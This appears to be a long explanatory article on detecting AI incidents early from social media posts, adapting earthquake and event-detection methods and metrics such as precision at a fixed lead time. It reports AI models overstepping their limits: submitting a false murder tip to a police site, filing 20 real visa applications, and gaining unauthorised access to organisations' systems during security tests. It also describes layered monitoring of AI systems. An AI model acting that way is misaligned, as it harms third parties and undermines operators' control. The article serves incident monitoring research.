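# Detecting AI incidents early from social media: which precision and lead-time trade-offs carry over from event detection

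## Event detection on social media and the reporting of AI incidents

Event detection means automatically discovering from a stream of text that something has happened. Since about 2010, much of the work on it has used public social media posts, especially on Twitter (X since 2023), and researchers have built systems that detect earthquakes and breaking news from what people write in the first minutes. AI incident reporting, a newer practice, collects accounts of harm done by AI systems so that developers and regulators can act on them and prevent repeats. People who see a chatbot or an AI agent fail may post about it, possibly before its developer knows. A regulator could watch for such posts much as seismologists have watched for the word "earthquake". Whether this would work as well for AI incidents depends mostly on how often the alerts are right and how early they come.

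### What goes in and what comes out

*Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes Toretter, a system that detected earthquakes from Twitter posts, without a seismometer. At 8:51:16 on 21 August 2009, a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck Chiba, east of Tokyo. Nineteen seconds later, Toretter e-mailed its subscribers that it had detected an earthquake around Chiba. The Japan Meteorological Agency announced the earthquake at 8:56.

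The input was a stream, meaning a continuous flow of time-stamped posts that a system reads as they arrive. Every three seconds Toretter searched Twitter for the words "earthquake" and "shaking". A classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples, then separated posts that reported a tremor happening now from posts that used the words in some other way, for instance to mention an earthquake conference or yesterday's shock. It made many mistakes: roughly 35% of the posts it accepted were false alarms. One accepted post therefore proved little. But if the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that *n* accepted posts are all wrong is 0.35 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the probability of a real earthquake is

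1 − 0.35ⁿ

which comes to 65% for one post, 88% for two and 96% for three. Toretter's threshold was 95%, so on this simple reckoning three posts would do. Independence is a strong assumption. Sakaki and colleagues defended it for earthquakes and typhoons, where they found very little spreading of information from user to user, and contrasted these with the launch of a video game, where news passed quickly along the network.

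The output was an alert, a message to a recipient that an event has probably occurred. Toretter's alerts also included an estimate of the event's location, based on the locations of the users who had posted.

### From newswire to Twitter

Research on event detection began with professional news. *Topic Detection and Tracking Pilot Study* (Allan, Carbonell and colleagues, 1998) reports the results of a pilot project sponsored by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, from September 1996 to October 1997. The project used nearly 16,000 stories from Reuters and CNN, in which annotators had marked every mention of 25 chosen events. It defined an event as "some unique thing that happens at some point in time", so the eruption of Mount Pinatubo on 15 June 1991 is an event, while volcanic eruption in general is a class of events. Participants had to split broadcast transcripts into separate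 stories, flag the first story about each new event, and find later stories about known events. In the live version of the flagging task, a system had to classify each story before it received the next one, as an early-warning system would.

The teams counted misses and false alarms, which was enough for newswire. Li, Chao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Event Detection from Social Media Stream* that the project assumed a stream without noise, in which every document is newsworthy, so its main score could leave out precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Precision could not be ignored on Twitter, where the stream was full of chat, advertisements, spam and rumour. A system that caught every event there might still overwhelm its users with false alerts.

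Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2010), in *Streaming First Story Detection with application to Twitter*, applied the task of flagging the first report of a new event to Twitter. They grouped similar posts using a technique whose time and memory needs don't grow with the stream. Other researchers watched for words whose frequency suddenly jumped. Twitter attracted researchers because it could be fast. *Beyond Trending Topics* (2011) noted that its users sometimes spread news of unplanned events before the traditional media did. Disaster agencies took an interest too. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) traces one of the earliest uses of Twitter in an emergency to the 2007 wildfires near San Diego. It also describes eight systems, at varying stages of maturity, for extracting information about crises from social media.

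All of this work depended on cheap data. In February 2023, Allem (2023) reported that Twitter was ending free access to its API, the interface through which programs fetch posts. Computing's *Twitter confirms* reported that qualified researchers could retrieve 10 million posts a month under the old terms. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* later found that access to one million posts a month cost $5,000. Some researchers stopped studying the platform. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University told The Verge (*Twitter just closed the book on academic research*, 2023) that she was "not studying Twitter at the moment". In April 2026, X replaced its cheapest paid plan, which cost $200 a month, with charges for actual use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*), but NetLab UFRJ judged that this left the basic structure unchanged.

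European law has begun to restore some access to X's data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, and Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of that to its treatment of researchers. X then promised eligible researchers free access to public data, and the European Commission gave it six months from July 2026 to deliver (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Eligible researchers must be independent of commercial interests and must study systemic risks in the European Union, so an AI company watching for failures of its own product would presumably have to pay.

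The older results are also hard to repeat. One of the larger public test collections, with 506 events, contains only post IDs, and Li and colleagues report that most of those posts are no longer available. Much of what the field knows about precision and earliness therefore comes from Twitter data that researchers can no longer collect on the same terms.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. This definition follows the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which lists the harms as injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

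If a fraudster uses AI to clone a relative's voice and the victim sends money, the financial loss makes the event an incident. If a bank employee stops the transfer, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have become an incident but did not. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is only a product error. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual of a public archive of such cases, gives the intercepted transfer and the ignored answer as examples. The guide also requires that something outside the system prevented the harm for an event to count as a near miss. A worker cutting the power to a dangerously moving robot meets this condition, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down has usually just worked as designed. To assess the AI's role, the guide considers whether the same harm would probably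 have happened in much the same way without the AI.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still found the field divided. The OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also includes near misses. This disagreement affects how a detection system's alerts are judged, since an alert about the intercepted transfer is a success by one definition and a false alarm by the other. Sidhu and colleagues also point out a problem that seismologists do not have, which is that nobody has agreed whether a failure that recurs across many users and deployments is one incident or hundreds. Unlike the eruption of Pinatubo, a chatbot's habit of giving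 dangerous medical advice may have no date.

### How AI incidents become known

The developer is often in the best position to see a failure, but harm may happen after the user has closed the window, when the developer's logs can't record it. Sidhu and colleagues describe layered monitoring in which fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for patterns that both missed. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the figure is only a loose guide to how often monitoring misses injury or fraud, but it shows substantial gaps even where a company is monitoring its own systems.

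Users fill part of the gap by reporting incidents to the company that made or deployed the system, or to the police if the matter is serious enough. Journalists pick up some of these cases and find others themselves. Public databases rely heavily on their coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* warned users to treat its contents as "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, and the OECD's monitor also draws on the news. Databases that work this way cannot record an incident before the press reports it, and they reflect the press's choice of stories, although some also accept submissions from the public.

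Researchers can look for AI incidents directly on social media instead of relying on the press. Some have done this on X with users' accounts of AI systems scheming, which means covertly working against what their users want. The remaining route is mandatory reporting to the authorities, which laws in the European Union, California and New York require of companies for certain serious incidents.

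A system that reads public posts is worth adding to these routes only if it detects incidents earlier or catches ones the others miss. Earthquake detection offers a hopeful precedent for catching missed incidents. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has long run "Did You Feel It?", an online form on which people report shaking. Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, tested a detector that used only tweets, and 11 of the 48 earthquakes it found had no response on the form.

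### Measuring an alert

The USGS detector looked for bursts, which are rises in the rate of posts on one subject well above its usual level. It compared the number of posts in the latest minute with the average per minute over the hour before, and an adjustable threshold set how large the jump had to be. Earle and colleagues tried three settings on tweets from 2009. They marked an alert as "possible" when the posts read like reports of shaking and clustered in time and place but no seismic catalogue listed an earthquake.

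| Setting | Real earthquakes | Possible earthquakes | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 61 | 10 | 75 | 42–49% |
| Moderate | 48 | 3 | 2 | 91–96% |
| Conservative | 18 | 1 | 0 | 95–100% |

Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real events of the kind sought. The lower figure in each row counts the possible earthquakes as errors, and the higher one counts them as real. The sensitive setting detects 13 more confirmed earthquakes than the moderate one but produces 73 more false alerts. The figures probably overstate the detector's performance somewhat, because the team tuned and tested it on the same data. The two false alerts at the moderate setting came from an earthquake drill and the sonic boom of a landing space shuttle.

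Recall is the share of target events for which the system raised an alert, and it depends heavily on which events count as targets. The moderate setting had a recall below 1% against the USGS global catalogue, which listed 5,175 earthquakes in the period, most of them too weak or too remote for anyone to feel. Sakaki and colleagues tested Toretter on shocks strong enough for most people indoors in Japan to notice, and it detected 24 out of 25.

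Lead time is how long before a chosen reference time an alert goes out. In the Chiba case, the alert went out a little over four minutes before the official announcement, which served as the reference time. About three-quarters of the USGS detections came within two minutes of the earthquake, while the agency's own public releases took two to twenty minutes. The gain was largest in regions with few seismic instruments.

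The base rate, meaning the share of incoming posts that report a real event of the kind sought, limits precision however good the classifier is. The OECD's monitor gives a rough idea of the base rate for AI, although it counts clusters of news articles, not posts. Of about 1,000 AI-related news events that it analyses in a day, around 10 prove to be incidents or hazards (its term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident). If a filter caught nine of those ten and wrongly passed only 5% of the rest, it would produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, a precision of 15%. If 100 of the 1,000 were real, the same filter's precision would be about 67%. Toretter worked in conditions nearer to the second case, since over one month its classifier accepted roughly one in eight of the posts its search words retrieved.

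### The price of waiting

Any detector can alert sooner by requiring less evidence, but it will then be wrong more often. This trade-off is unusually favorable for earthquakes. By the formula above, Toretter would have been right about 65% of the time if it had acted on one accepted post, and 96% if it had waited for three. The Chiba earthquake drew 52 posts in ten minutes, so waiting for three would have delayed the alert by seconds. Even an undersea earthquake between Kyushu and Shikoku that drew only three posts in ten minutes led to an e-mail within 34 seconds.

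An AI failure may happen in a private conversation that only one person sees. A second post about it may come a week later, or from somebody who has only read the first, so waiting for one may delay an alert a lot and add little evidence. But a delay may also do less harm than it does with earthquakes. A person 100 kilometres from an earthquake has about 20 seconds before the shaking arrives, and a warning after that is useless to them. A developer whose chatbot has been giving harmful advice for a month may lose little by hearing of it tomorrow instead of today. The same gain in precision could therefore require a longer delay for AI incidents than for earthquakes, but the people receiving the alerts could also tolerate a longer delay.

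## Defining a detection, its clock and its score

Earle and colleagues could count 48 of their moderate setting's alerts as correct because a seismic catalogue listed matching earthquakes, and they could measure how fast the alerts were because they knew when each earthquake began. Someone building a detector for AI incidents has neither a comparable catalogue nor known start times. Before choosing an algorithm, they have to decide what counts as an event, which list of true events to check alerts against, and which moment to time them from. Each decision can change the score a lot even if the alerts stay the same.

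### Deciding which events count

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia Police Department website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip ended up in the police's spam and never reached a homicide investigator.

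As with the intercepted bank transfer, whether an alert about the tip is correct or false depends on which definition of an AI incident the evaluator chooses. The OECD requires harm, which is hard to find here because nobody acted on the tip. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, it could be a near miss, because the spam folder was outside the AI system and kept the tip from investigators. US federal agencies added a third category, the "control incident", in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that in a control incident, an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The tip might not qualify, because Anthropic's instructions left the use of forms open. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations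 and internal use* (2026) does say that the model should not have submitted sensitive forms on real websites, but rates the real-world impact of the cases it covers as minimal.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count repeats. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. A detector that raised one alert about these applications would have a recall of 100% if they count as one event and 5% if they count as 20 events.

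Then there must be a rule for matching alerts to events. In Twitter research, Li and colleagues note, an event usually counts as detected if some alert shares a certain number of posts or terms with it, and the number varies between studies. A loose rule gives credit for luck. *Targeted Event Detection* makes this point with an imaginary monkey that raises alarms at random, in a paper that counts an event as detected if any alarm comes within a set window after its start. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) gives the general formula, and it is easy to put numbers in. If the monkey raises an alarm on 5% of days and the window is 14 days long, the chance that it "detects" any given event is

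1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Popular chatbots fail in some way almost every week, so a rule that matched detections to incidents only by product and two-week period would make a poor AI incident detector look good. The rule should at least require the same kind of failure as well.

### The missing catalogue

Seismometers record an earthquake whether or not anyone posts about it, so the seismic catalogue is independent of the tweets that a detector uses. AI failures have no such instrument, and the nearest substitutes are public databases, which depend largely on the press.

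Judging a detector against a press-based database can make its score too low or too high. If the detector finds a real failure that no journalist ever covers, the database has no matching entry and the alert counts as false. The score can be too high because journalists find some stories on social media, so part of the database may come from the same posts that the detector reads, and the detector will do well on that part.

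The databases also contain cases that some evaluators would not want to count. In March 2026, a conversation went viral in which Claude, answering a hypothetical question, reasoned that it would be logical to kill a human to achieve its goal. No harm occurred, as OECD's *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026) acknowledges, but the case still has a page in the OECD's monitor. An AI wrote that page's summary, so anyone who scores a detector against the monitor is partly comparing one automated judgement with another.

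The alternative is to have people read each alert and judge whether it describes a real incident. This works for failures that never reached the press, but reviewers often have only a screenshot and a complaint to go on, and even experts disagree about what such a post shows. Earle and colleagues had to mark only 3 of the 53 alerts from the moderate setting as "possible". The share of alerts that reviewers can't decide is likely to be larger for AI incidents, and the evaluator must say in advance how those alerts will be treated.

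### The clocks of an incident

Times in earthquake detection can be measured from the earthquake's start, but an AI incident has several possible reference times, which may be months apart. The police and Anthropic have supplied most of the dates for the Philadelphia tip. ABC News gives the time of the tip and the dates of discovery and notice, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) places the first coverage within two days of the notice.

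| Clock | Date in 2026 | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | 0 |
| First public post | Probably none before October | – |
| Developer's discovery | 28 September | 72 |
| Notice to the police | 7 October | 81 |
| Press coverage | 9 October | 83 |

If somebody had posted about the tip and a detector had raised an alert on 1 October, the alert would have come 75 days after the event. It would have been three days late for Anthropic, six days early for the police and eight days early for newspaper readers. A company selling the detector could truthfully advertise a lead time of eight days, even though Anthropic would have learned nothing new from the alert.

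The event against which lead time should be measured depends on who receives the alert. A developer benefits only if the alert arrives before it discovers the incident itself. For a regulator or an affected party, lead time should be measured against the developer's notification to them, which the law may require within as little as 24 hours in the most serious cases. Measuring against press coverage overstates lead time because coverage usually comes late, but its date is the easiest to find and probably the most tempting to use for that reason.

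The police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They heard of it after 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. Faster notification could have saved nine days at most, so nearly all the room for improvement was in detection. Reading social media would probably not have helped, because the model sent the tip during Anthropic's own work, with no customer watching, and the police did not know they had received it. A case like this has no public post to detect until somebody discloses it, and a score based on alerts alone will never include the miss.

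Some incidents, such as a chatbot repeatedly giving dangerous medical advice, have no clear start date. The incident may have begun with a software update, the first bad answer or the first person who followed one. Researchers who look for gambling problems in people's posts have faced a similar difficulty. In a 2025 competition, even the users in the low-risk group were already at some risk. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) argues that "early" therefore had to mean close to the moment when a user crossed a critical threshold, rather than before the risk began. An evaluator could likewise date the chatbot incident from a chosen threshold, such as the first injury.

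Existing databases give limited help with this. The AI Incident Database's entry 1499, which concerns false or misleading information in litigation, has one incident date, 6 May 2026, and a count of two reports. An evaluator would have to look elsewhere for the date the developer found out, which in most cases the developer will not have published.

### Precision at a fixed lead time

With an event definition, a list of true events and a reference time in place, the evaluator can combine correctness and earliness in one measure. Precision at a fixed lead time is the share of all alerts that are correct and that came at least a stated time before the reference time. If *L* is the required lead time, then

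precision at *L* = (correct alerts raised at least *L* before the reference time) ÷ (all alerts)

Suppose a detector raises 40 alerts in a month, and 24 of them match real events. Sixteen of those 24 come at least 6 hours before the reference time, and 8 come at least 24 hours before it.

| Requirement | Alerts that meet it | Share of all 40 alerts | Share of the 24 correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
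| Correct | 24 | 60% | 100% |
| Correct and at least 6 hours early | 16 | 40% | 67% |
| Correct and at least 24 hours early | 8 | 20% | 33% |

The third column is precision at a fixed lead time. A recipient who opens an alert has a 40% chance of finding a real event, detected at least six hours early. The last column covers only the correct alerts and shows how early they were. Reporting that "two-thirds of our detections were at least six hours early" would be accurate but would omit the 16 false alerts, and even hundreds more false alerts would not change that figure.

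Other counting choices can change the precision of the same 40 alerts from 60% to 43%, 71% or 75%. If reviewers cannot decide about 6 of the 16 unmatched alerts, leaving those out gives 24 correct alerts out of 34, a precision of 71%, and raises precision at six hours from 40% to 47%. If the 24 correct alerts concern only 12 events, and each event counts once while each false alert still counts separately, precision falls to 12 out of 28, or 43%. *Efficient Novelty Detection Methods for Early Warning of Potential Fatal Diseases* (2022), which deals with sudden drops in blood pressure and racing heartbeats, uses a measure called reduced precision that also groups false alarms. If the 16 false alerts came from only four misunderstandings, this measure would give 12 out of 16, or 75%.

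For AI incidents, grouping alerts makes sense if the pipeline merges duplicates before anyone sees them. If a person has to open every alert, each one should count separately.

Changing the reference time can matter as much. Suppose the lead times in the example are measured from the first news report, and the developers had discovered each failure 18 hours before that report. An alert then had to come at least 24 hours before the report to be 6 hours ahead of the developers. Only 8 alerts came that early, so precision at six hours drops from 40% to 20%.

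Some events have no reference time because the press never covers them, so even a correct alert about one fails the six-hour test. If 4 of the 8 correct alerts that failed were about such events, counting them as early would raise precision at six hours to 50%. This seems fairer, because finding what journalists miss is one of the main reasons to build such a system. But a recent event may lack coverage only because the press has not reported it yet, so the evaluator should wait some weeks before counting an alert as early for this reason.

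The required lead time should be the time the recipient needs to act. If a developer needs six hours to investigate a report and switch off a faulty feature, six hours is a sensible value of *L*. The measure then gives an alert seven hours early the same credit as one a month early. It also does not account for events the detector missed.

### Plotting delay against false alarms

The activity monitoring curve, introduced in *Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999), shows the whole range of trade-offs open to a detector rather than a single lead time. One of its uses was in telephone fraud detection. Provost's talk *Activity Monitoring* (2001) gives the example of a Brooklyn customer whose account shows five fraudulent calls over two days in January 1995. A program that flags only the last call correctly identifies a compromised account, but too late to prevent the fraud. Provost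 therefore made the benefit of a correct alarm depend on when it came, and recommended counting false alarms per unit of time.

To draw the curve, an evaluator runs the detector over test data with a very high threshold and records the number of false alarms per month and the average delay between the start of an event and its first alarm. The evaluator then lowers the threshold step by step and repeats the measurement. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. As the threshold falls, the delay gets shorter and false alarms become more frequent.

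The curve is common in research on spotting disease outbreaks from routine health data. *EigenEvent* (2014) uses it to compare outbreak detectors on 100 data sets, where a perfect result would be a one-day delay with no false alarms. Its own method was the best on both counts for users who would accept 2.8 to 3.3 false alarms a month, but not at every setting. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) uses only the part of the curve with a false alarm rate below 5%, because a health department would not tolerate more. A comparison of AI incident detectors could restrict the curve in the same way once a regulator had said how many false alerts its staff can handle.

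The curve has no axis for missed events, so *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* gives a missed outbreak a delay equal to the outbreak's whole length. This can hide differences that matter to a health official. If every outbreak lasts ten days, a detector that catches all of them after five days has the same average delay as one that catches half of them immediately and misses the rest, and the two could sit at the same point on the curve. The convention may not work at all for AI failures, because a failure that nobody has fixed has no end and therefore no length.

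Some researchers average the delay over detected cases only, which creates the opposite problem. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), on early warning of failures in dialogues and AI agents' work, defines earliness as the turn of the alarm divided by the total number of turns. An alarm at turn 5 of 20 scores 0.25, and lower is better. Cases that never triggered an alarm are left out of the average, unless there were no alarms at all. A detector could therefore improve its earliness by never raising an alarm in cases that take a while to recognise. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) takes a more informative approach. It measures the rate of missed alarms as well as false alarms and delay, plots that rate separately, and compares methods at a threshold where each misses 5% of faults.

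The curve also doesn't show precision, because precision depends on the base rate. If a detector raises 30 false alarms a month, half its alerts are correct when it also finds 30 real events that month, but only about 3% are correct when it finds one. Both cases could fall at the same point on the curve. Applying a curve from outbreak research to AI incidents would first require knowing how common the incidents are.

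A more basic obstacle is that the delay is measured from the start of the event, which is often the hardest time to establish for an AI incident. Precision at a fixed lead time requires only the time of a later moment, such as a news report or a notice to a regulator, which is usually recorded. It is therefore the more practical measure for AI incidents at present, although the curve contains more information when the start is known.

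### Scores that combine errors and delay

Other researchers fold everything into one number. For people who search posts for early signs of depression or compulsive gambling, a popular choice has been the early risk detection error, or ERDE. A program reads one user's posts in order and may raise an alarm after any of them. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the cost of each outcome in the first competition that used the score:

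- an alarm about a user who is not depressed costs about 0.13
- silence about a user who is depressed costs 1
- a correct alarm after *k* posts costs 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k*−*o*))
- silence about a user who is not depressed costs nothing

The final score is the average penalty over all users, so lower is better. *o* is a deadline, counted in posts. If the deadline is five posts, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.02 after one post, 0.5 after five and 0.99 after ten, which is almost as bad as raising no alarm. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) argues that this is justified because late detection of depression can have serious consequences.

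Under these costs, an alarm after one post lowers the expected cost if the chance that the user is depressed is above about 12%. After ten posts, the chance has to be above about 95%, because a correct alarm now lowers the cost by almost nothing and a false one still adds 0.13. A program that follows the score will therefore raise alarms on weak evidence at first and then raise almost none, even as its evidence improves. That would be a bad policy for AI incidents. A developer whose chatbot gives harmful advice would still want an alarm after the tenth post, because the harm continues until somebody fixes the fault.

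ERDE also measures time in posts. This is reasonable for one person's writing, but ten posts about an AI failure may arrive within a minute or over several months.

ERDE's users have criticised it too. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) found that the version with a five-post deadline was "not a meaningful metric" for its competition, because it favoured programs that did well on users with few posts in total, whatever their overall performance. *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* proposed a latency-weighted F1 score instead. F1 is a standard average of precision and recall that is high only when both are. The new score lowers F1 according to the median number of posts that the program read before a correct alarm, as *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and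 Gambling Disorder* (2022) explains. A perfect program scores 1. Late correct alarms still get some credit, which suits AI incidents better, but the median can be low even when almost half the correct alarms come very late. ERDE is still used despite these objections, and *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) even uses it to design the quantity that a model is trained to minimise.

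A single number is useful for ranking competition entries but less useful to a regulator choosing a detector, because somebody else has already decided how many false alarms a day's delay is worth. Both scores also require the evaluator to know which cases the program missed. The organisers of a depression competition know this because they have labelled every user in the test set, but nobody has labelled every post about AI.

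### Recall when only the alerts have labels

The easiest way to evaluate a detector on a live stream is to let it run and have people check its alerts. In the example, they would find that 24 of the 40 alerts were correct. But the evaluator can't calculate recall from these labels, because they don't show how many real events there were. If each correct alert concerned a different event, recall was 80% if there were 30 real events that month and 1% if there were 2,400.

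Reviewers could read a random sample of the posts that raised no alert, but real reports are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. Suppose a million posts contain 100 real reports, of which the detector finds 24. A random sample of 10,000 posts that raised no alert would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 76 missed reports, and reviewers would have a nearly even chance of finding none.

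Even a developer with complete records can misjudge how many incidents it has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

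Finding known cases again is a useful test of recall, but four is a small sample. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen, if its chances on each were independent. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents.

An evaluator can run a similar test on a detector that reads public posts. The evaluator collects incidents that became known in some other way, such as through court records or a developer's own disclosures, and checks how many the detector had found. If it had found 6 of 30, its recall on known incidents would be 20%. Its recall on all incidents is probably lower, because incidents that become known tend to be conspicuous, and more people post about those. A failure like the Philadelphia tip, which nobody outside the company noticed for 81 days,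 enters the list only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

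## Choosing which sources to watch

Source curation means choosing which accounts, platforms and search terms a system reads. This choice limits recall. If a detector finds only 6 of 30 known incidents, its algorithm may be poor, or people may have reported the other 24 in sources it doesn't read. Curation can also raise precision a good deal by increasing the base rate, which is the share of the posts it reads that report real incidents.

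Suppose one post in 1,000 on a platform reports a real AI failure, and a classifier accepts 90% of the real reports and 1% of everything else. About 8% of the posts it accepts are then real reports. If the same classifier reads only chosen accounts, where six posts in 1,000 are real reports, its precision rises to about 35%. But if those accounts write only 30% of the platform's real reports, the share of reports it finds falls from 90% to 27%. Lead time can increase or decrease, since the chosen accounts may hear of an event before most people do, or only after somebody else has posted about it.

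### Sources that add to one another

Leskovec, Krause and colleagues (2007), in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*, asked which blogs a person should read to learn of important stories early. They treated this as equivalent to placing sensors in a water network to detect contamination. Their data covered about 45,000 blogs in 2006. A post, the posts that linked to it, and the posts that linked to those in turn formed a cascade. A good set of blogs joined the important cascades while they were still small.

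Reading the most popular blogs is wasteful because many of them cover the same stories. An invented example with AI failures shows the problem. The figures show how many hours before the press each source mentioned a failure.

| Source | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User forum | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Issue tracker | 9 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| App reviews | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

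For somebody who can watch only two sources, the forum and the app reviews are a better pair than the forum and the issue tracker. Together they save 23 hours. The forum and the tracker have the highest totals, but the tracker adds nothing to the forum because the forum was earlier both times.

The example has a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. If *f*(*A*) is the value of a set of sources *A*, and *B* is a larger set that includes all of *A*, then for any further source *s*

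*f*(*A* + *s*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* + *s*) − *f*(*B*)

In words, a new source adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that contains it. This makes a simple "greedy" algorithm work well:

1. Start with no sources and calculate what each would add on its own.
2. Choose the one that adds most.
3. Recalculate what each remaining source would add to those already chosen.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the budget runs out.

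If all sources take the same effort to monitor, the result is guaranteed to have at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible set. Leskovec and colleagues also developed a version of the algorithm that ran about 700 times faster. A source's contribution never grows as the collection gets larger, so its last calculated contribution is an upper limit on its current one. The program can therefore skip recalculating any source whose last figure is already too low for it to be chosen next.

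Some blogs take more effort to read than others. When the team measured reading effort by the number of posts, the algorithm chose small blogs that summarised other people's stories over large blogs. These choices did less well on later data, because some of the small blogs had caught big stories by luck. The same could easily happen with AI incidents, since an evaluator may have only a few dozen past cases with a known first public post.

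The algorithm requires only a record of which source mentioned each past event and when. The cascades came from links between blogs, but the algorithm would work just as well with ten people who noticed the same fault independently. However, it does require sources that report events repeatedly. A person whose chatbot once recommended a dangerous dose of medicine probably won't be the first to report the next failure, but that report might appear on the forum where they posted. For AI incidents, the method therefore seems better suited to choosing forums and issue trackers than individual accounts.

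### Experts against a random sample

Ghosh, Zafar and colleagues (2013), in *On Sampling the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether following experts is better than following a random selection of posts. They counted Twitter users as experts if other users had put them on at least ten lists about one topic, which gave 584,759 experts. They collected everything these experts posted in December 2012, about 0.55% of all tweets, and compared it with a random sample of the same size. Paid reviewers judged 200 tweets from each sample, and the team checked a million links from each against blacklists.

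| | Experts | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with useful information on a topic | 43% | 7% |
| Conversational tweets | 41% | 82% |
| Blacklisted links per million | 129 | 1,520 |

For a news detector, this is roughly a sixfold increase in the base rate. The experts' first tweet also came before the random sample's for all three unforeseen events that the team examined: by about 2 minutes for the death of singer Jenni Rivera in an air crash, 10 minutes for the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School and 11 minutes for a helicopter crash in Nigeria.

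Three events are a small sample, but there is good reason to expect the pattern. A random 0.55% sample has an even chance of including a post about an event only after about 126 people have posted. In all three cases, the first tweet in the random sample was a retweet of an expert or another popular user, so the sample picked up the news once enough people had passed it on. However, slow collection can easily erase the lead. *What You Like* (2022) describes a later system, built by some of the same researchers, that collected experts' tweets every 15 minutes, which is longer than any of the three leads.

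Much of the advantage came from journalists and media accounts, which hear about air crashes quickly. When a chatbot invents a drug interaction, journalists are unlikely to be told, and an AI expert will usually learn of it only if the user posts about it and the post reaches them. This does happen, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the experts retweeted ordinary users about as readily as other people did. But a post such as "asked it to tidy my inbox and it deleted everything" may well look like conversation, which the expert sample cuts most. The precision result could therefore carry over to AI incidents that are already becoming news, but the first complaint from an ordinary user would be easier to miss.

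A fixed list of experts also goes out of date. *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* (2024) notes that random sampling, unlike expert sampling, adapts automatically as a network grows and changes. This matters for AI because a new product can gain millions of users and its own forum within months.

### Friends as sensors

People at the centre of a social network tend to catch whatever spreads through it sooner than others, but finding them normally requires a map of the whole network. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, proposed monitoring the friends of randomly chosen people instead, and studied this method during a flu outbreak at Harvard College in 2009. These friends are better connected on average, because a person with many friends has more chances to be picked as someone's friend.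 If nine people in a group of ten follow only the tenth, choosing a person at random finds the tenth 10% of the time, while choosing a random person and then someone they follow finds the tenth 90% of the time.

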